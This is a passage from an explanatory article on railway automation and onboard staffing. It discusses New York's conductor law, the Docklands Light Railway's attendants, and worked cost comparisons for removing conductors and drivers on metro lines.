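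But a staffing law can also stop a company from removing people too early. Marron Institute's *Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* quotes Andrew Rein of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, as saying that the MTA could face an $800 million cash shortfall from 2030. An operator short of money has a reason to decide it no longer needs its conductors, even if it hasn't replaced what they do. Uber made a similar decision when it cut its test crews from two people to one before the fatal crash in Tempe.

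A better law would specify the tasks to be done rather than the job title of the person doing them. Britain's regulator does this by requiring an unattended railway to perform at least as well as a staffed one. New York could require a conductor on each line until the MTA has shown an independent body that it can evacuate a full train, help disabled passengers and respond to assaults without a conductor. The legislature could also make the rule expire after a fixed period unless it votes to renew it, so that the rule has to be justified again.

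Almost every American transit system still requires an operator on board, according to Fortune. Such a rule makes little difference until a railway's trains can run unattended, and by then the people who would lose their jobs have a strong reason to defend it.

### The Docklands Light Railway

An attendant on each Docklands Light Railway train in east London closes the doors, checks tickets and helps passengers, and can drive the train from a panel at the front if the automation fails.

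The line could technically run unattended, but its attendants stay on only partly for reasons unrelated to the technology. The line has no platform screen doors, and many of its stations have no staff. To meet the Office of Rail and Road's current principles without attendants, the operator would need doors or sensors along the platforms, and people who could reach a stranded train quickly. The regulator cites Glasgow's platform barriers and new control centre as signs of how thinking about risk has developed since this line opened in 1987.

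The attendants therefore still do work that nothing else on the line is ready to do. At the same time, the railway already has many of the benefits of automation. Transport Infrastructure Ireland lists what a metro gains when its driver leaves the cab but stays on the train:

- Removing the cab makes room for about 5–10% more passengers. On a line with 30 trains, that is as much space as one and a half to three extra trains would provide.
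- Trains can reverse sooner at the end of the line, because nobody has to walk to the other end first.
- The person is visible to passengers and can check tickets, so the railway may not need separate inspectors.

Removing onboard staff altogether mainly adds flexibility. The operator no longer has to fit its timetable around shifts and meal breaks, and can send out extra trains when a rugby match goes into extra time. Termini also don't need extra platforms for changing crews.

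The main cost of keeping attendants is their pay. The metro line used in earlier examples, with its 197,100 train-hours a year, would need about 131 attendants working 1,500 hours each. If each costs £50,000 a year to employ, the line pays about £6.6 million. If the attendants replace 30 ticket inspectors who cost the same, the net cost falls to about £5.1 million, so checking tickets can make a real difference to whether attendants are worth keeping. These figures are illustrative and are not from the Docklands railway's accounts.

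### What removing staff saves

The published figures for New York differ apparently because they cover different changes. Hochul's $10 million is apparently the cost of adding conductors to trains that now run without them. The larger figures are savings from taking conductors off trains that still have them. The MTA estimated that one-person operation could save $221 million a year, according to Streetsblog NYC's *The Price is Wrong* (2022), and Rein puts the saving at over $440 million as conductors retire or move to other jobs. Neither estimate includes the further saving from removing drivers.

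The MTA's capital programmes for 2020 to 2029 include $10.4 billion for modern signals. Ignoring interest, annual savings of $440 million would take about 24 years to match that sum, and savings of $221 million would take about 47. But the new signals also let the MTA run more trains, and the subway already runs some one-person trains. The full $10.4 billion is therefore not a cost of crew reduction, and the investment would not be wasted if conductors stayed, though some opponents of the bill come close to treating it that way.

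Paris's Line 4 is a better guide to the cost of full conversion, because its €480 million included platform doors as well as signalling. Running all 52 trains 18 hours a day, which is more than the service requires, would take about 228 drivers. At €70,000 each, doing without them would save at most €16 million a year, so savings on drivers' wages alone would take about 30 years to cover the cost of conversion. The case for converting an old line therefore depends heavily on running more trains and on whether the signals needed replacing anyway.

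A new line can be a better prospect for automation than an existing one, because its builders have to buy signals and build platforms anyway. Los Angeles is considering a fully automated line through the Santa Monica Mountains. But low staffing doesn't guarantee that a line can cover its costs. Jacksonville's driverless Skyway, in Florida, is due to close indefinitely because of budget cuts.

Whether a railway can afford a permanent attendant depends heavily on how many people are on the train. At £50,000 a year for 1,500 hours, an attendant costs about £33 an hour. If a metro train carries 200 people and each rides for 20 minutes, it provides 600 journeys an hour, and the attendant adds less than 6p to the cost of each. On a rural train with 20 people, the same attendant adds about 56p, nearly a third of the £1.80 that Glasgow earns per journey.

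This is difficult for rural railways, because the lines that can least afford a person on board often have level crossings and little protection for the track. JR Kyushu keeps a person on board but requires less training. On a busy metro, 6p a journey may be a fair price for help and reassurance, and a city could reasonably decide to pay it permanently, especially if removing staff would mean rebuilding every platform.

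The city would still lose some flexibility, since every extra train needs another attendant and a staff shortage can force it to cancel trains. A line that can run unattended but usually has staff on board avoids this problem, because a train can still leave if its attendant is ill. But the operator has to meet the full safety requirements for unattended running, since attendants who move among the passengers, as Delhi's operators did, aren't watching the track.
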